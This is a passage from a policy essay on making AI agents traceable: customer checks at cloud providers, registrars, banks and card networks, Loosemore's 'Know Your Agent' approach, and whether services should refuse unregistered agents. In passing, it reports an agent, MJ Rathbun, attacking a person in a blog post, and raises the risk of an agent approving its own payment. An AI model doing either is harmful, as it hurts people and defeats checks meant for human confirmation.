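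In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Security Magazine, the companies would also have had to identify those customers' beneficial owners, but could have applied for an exemption if they had a programme to deter abuse. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, note that the proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services, content delivery networks and the services that look up domain names.

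The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed no further step.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, wanted the government to revise or rescind the order behind the proposal. It called customer checks costly, especially burdensome for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The last objection is strong if the aim is to stop professional criminals, who can use a stolen identity or a foreign host, but weaker if the aim is to contact someone whose agent has gone wrong, since most careless customers would give their real names.

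A different American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips remotely.

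The rule gives data centres a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which would be useful information in a registry. But it won't reach ordinary agents. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and an Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800, so a customer would need roughly 760 of them. A machine with eight H100s, enough to run many agents at once, reaches about 1% of the threshold. The rule also doesn't cover what software the customer runs.

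For agents, a better duty would be for D to keep a verified contact for each customer and forward complaints within an hour. D wouldn't have to inspect what the agent was doing. If C let other companies run agents on its account, D would have to hold C to the same duty, because otherwise an investigator would get no further than C.

### Domain registrars

Domain registrars already have to collect contact details under their contracts with ICANN, and EU law requires them to verify the data. An agent that signs its web requests needs somewhere to publish its key. If the key is published on a registered domain, the registrar could help an investigator trace a signature to the agent's operator.

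An agent that doesn't identify itself doesn't need a domain. It can visit websites, write emails and submit code through accounts on other people's sites. Registrars are therefore useful mainly for checking operators who have already chosen to be visible.

### Banks and card networks

Banks know much more about their customers than registrars do. American banks, for example, have to collect beneficial-owner information for business accounts, and many LEI records lack this information. In November 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, proposed changing this requirement, including how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

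A bank normally identifies the person or company that owns the account, though, not the software using it. Card networks have started to identify the software too. Mastercard announced its Agent Pay programme in April 2025 and planned to register and verify agents before they could pay. That October, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop check an approved agent's signature.

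These programmes are still young. In an August briefing, *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) described agents that pay by themselves as being at the margins. Loosemore thinks the early payment schemes show how a signed instruction from the customer, a tightly restricted means of payment, and a proper record might fit together.

The restricted means of payment may be the most useful of the three for agents built on open weights. Suppose a customer gives an agent a card number that works at one shop, for up to 100 euros, until Friday. If the agent malfunctions, it can lose at most 100 euros, no matter who trained its model. The card network could ask for the operator's name and product identifier before issuing the number.

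An operator can avoid the programme by letting the agent type an ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout page. E's 40,000-euro bank transfer wouldn't go through a card network. Some harmful agents never spend anything, such as MJ Rathbun, which attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post.

### When the agent looks like the customer

The operator of the service that an agent contacts is the last party that can ask for a record, and the only one that sees the action itself. The operator can set its own terms and refuse anyone who breaks them, but it may not be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent.

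E's finance director could log in to the bank and then let an agent take over her browser. The bank would see her usual account, cookies and device. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the briefing for managers who will have to deal with such agents. Some agents run in cloud browsers and sign their requests, but others work in the user's own browser or phone and may look exactly like the user. Behavioural detection may suggest that software is clicking, but it can't reliably show whether the customer authorised it. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

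"Know Your Agent" has two parts. In the first, when an agent presents evidence, the service checks who runs the agent, whether the customer's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. It then issues a receipt so the customer can see, stop or challenge what the agent did. In the second, which applies even when the agent presents no evidence, the service limits the action itself before anything important happens, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer or a way to undo the result.

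A diagram in the briefing sums up the first check as "No signature, no entry". That rule can work on a channel that only agents use, but on the bank's ordinary customer pages it would also lock out human customers, because they don't sign their requests.

In E's case, the bank could hold any payment above 10,000 euros to a new account and send the director the supplier's name and account number. She could then notice the wrong account, whether an agent, a fraudster or a tired colleague had typed it. The message has to go to a device the agent can't use, because an agent that also runs on her phone could approve its own payment.

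These limits don't depend on anyone else. Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a way to reverse an agent's actions helps immediately, even if few others adopt it. The bank could introduce a cap and a delay next month without waiting for a registry, but it would still need records to find the other customers at risk from the same fault.

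### A firm, a hobbyist and a criminal

Suppose all six points of contact ask for what they reasonably can. C is the law-abiding firm. The hobbyist is a student who runs a small open model on her laptop, tells it to improve volunteer software projects, and goes on holiday. The criminal lives abroad and wants to steal money from E.

| | C | Student | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Names B's model, which leads to A's | Downloads it and tells nobody what it is for | Gets a copy privately |
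| Computer | Verified account at D | Laptop at home | Account in a false name |
| Domain | Publishes C's keys | None | None, or one with false details |
| Payment | Limits set by E | None | E's own account |
| Service | Signed requests | Her account on a code-sharing site | A stolen login |
| Likely outcome | The bank reaches C within an hour | The site suspends her account and emails her | E's limits may stop the payment, but the trail ends at a false name |

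The system works well for C, although C would probably have answered the bank's call without it. With the system, the bank knows whom to phone and other customers hear about the fault.

It could make the most difference to the student, who isn't hiding from anyone but has never thought about registration. None of the first five points of contact would ask her about her agent. The code-sharing site could ask her to mark the account as automated and give an emergency contact. The software she uses to run the agent could ask the same questions during installation, and stop the agent if she doesn't respond to a message within a day. She has the code, so she could remove that feature, but a careless person is unlikely to bother.

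The person behind MJ Rathbun was harder to reach than this student because they had taken care to stay anonymous. A site could still have suspended the agent's account, but it might not have been able to tell Shambaugh who was responsible.

Registration does little to stop a criminal directly. It may force him to steal a registered agent's key or a customer's login, which takes more work and gives the victim a chance to notice. Ordinary security matters more. The NCSC believes good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. It says the current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier.

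### Should services refuse unregistered agents?

An agent registry will probably need a rule like "no LEI, no trade", under which unregistered agents are refused, because a hobbyist or a small firm gains little from being easy to contact. Refusing unregistered agents also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people, which Chan and colleagues mention as a danger of anonymous agents.

But the case for refusal depends on what the agent wants to do. Suppose one in 1,000 payment orders from unregistered agents is fraudulent, and every order is for 40,000 euros. The bank or its customers lose an average of 40 euros per order, so it is worth spending a few euros to phone the payer, and reasonable to refuse the order if nobody answers. Now suppose one in 20 code contributions from unregistered agents wastes ten minutes of a volunteer's time, an average of 30 seconds per contribution. A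 project that refused them all would also lose the 19 in 20 that cause no trouble. The volunteers might prefer to limit how many contributions each account can make.

A general refusal would be hard on small firms. If registration cost 2,000 euros a year in fees and staff time, C could cover it by charging each of its 1,000 customers 2 euros, while a competitor with ten customers would have to charge each of them 200 euros. Fees should therefore rise with the number of customers or the sums an agent can move, and an agent that only reads public pages shouldn't need to register.

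Open-source developers worry instead that they might have to answer for copies they can't control. A publisher that had to identify every user of its model couldn't comply, and might stop publishing. Even Anthropic, which sells closed models, joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open weights in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A publisher should only have to describe its model accurately and provide a way to warn people about faults, and whoever runs the agent should answer for what it does.

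Some people need to stay anonymous, such as an employee who might use an agent to report a dangerous employer. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's credentials could reveal only that a real person is responsible, or that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity, though a breach or a court order could still expose it. It would be safer to require registration for an agent that sends thousands of complaints, but not for a single complaint.

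Registration wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of complaints. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Those objections came from real taxpayers, so the municipality would have had just as many to read even if each had carried a valid identifier.

A sudden requirement could also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for all users because it could not quickly establish one fact about them. Banks should announce the start date well in advance and apply the requirement first to large payments to new accounts.

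Harm to competition may be the hardest problem to control. A shop could refuse price-comparison agents and call it a safety measure, or a card network could approve its largest partners' agents first and leave a small developer waiting for months. Services that refuse unregistered agents should accept any registry that meets published standards, including one that a non-profit runs for hobbyists. Loosemore proposes that a service give a reason whenever it turns an agent away. The small developer would also need an independent body to appeal to, with a deadline for decisions short enough for the business to survive the wait.
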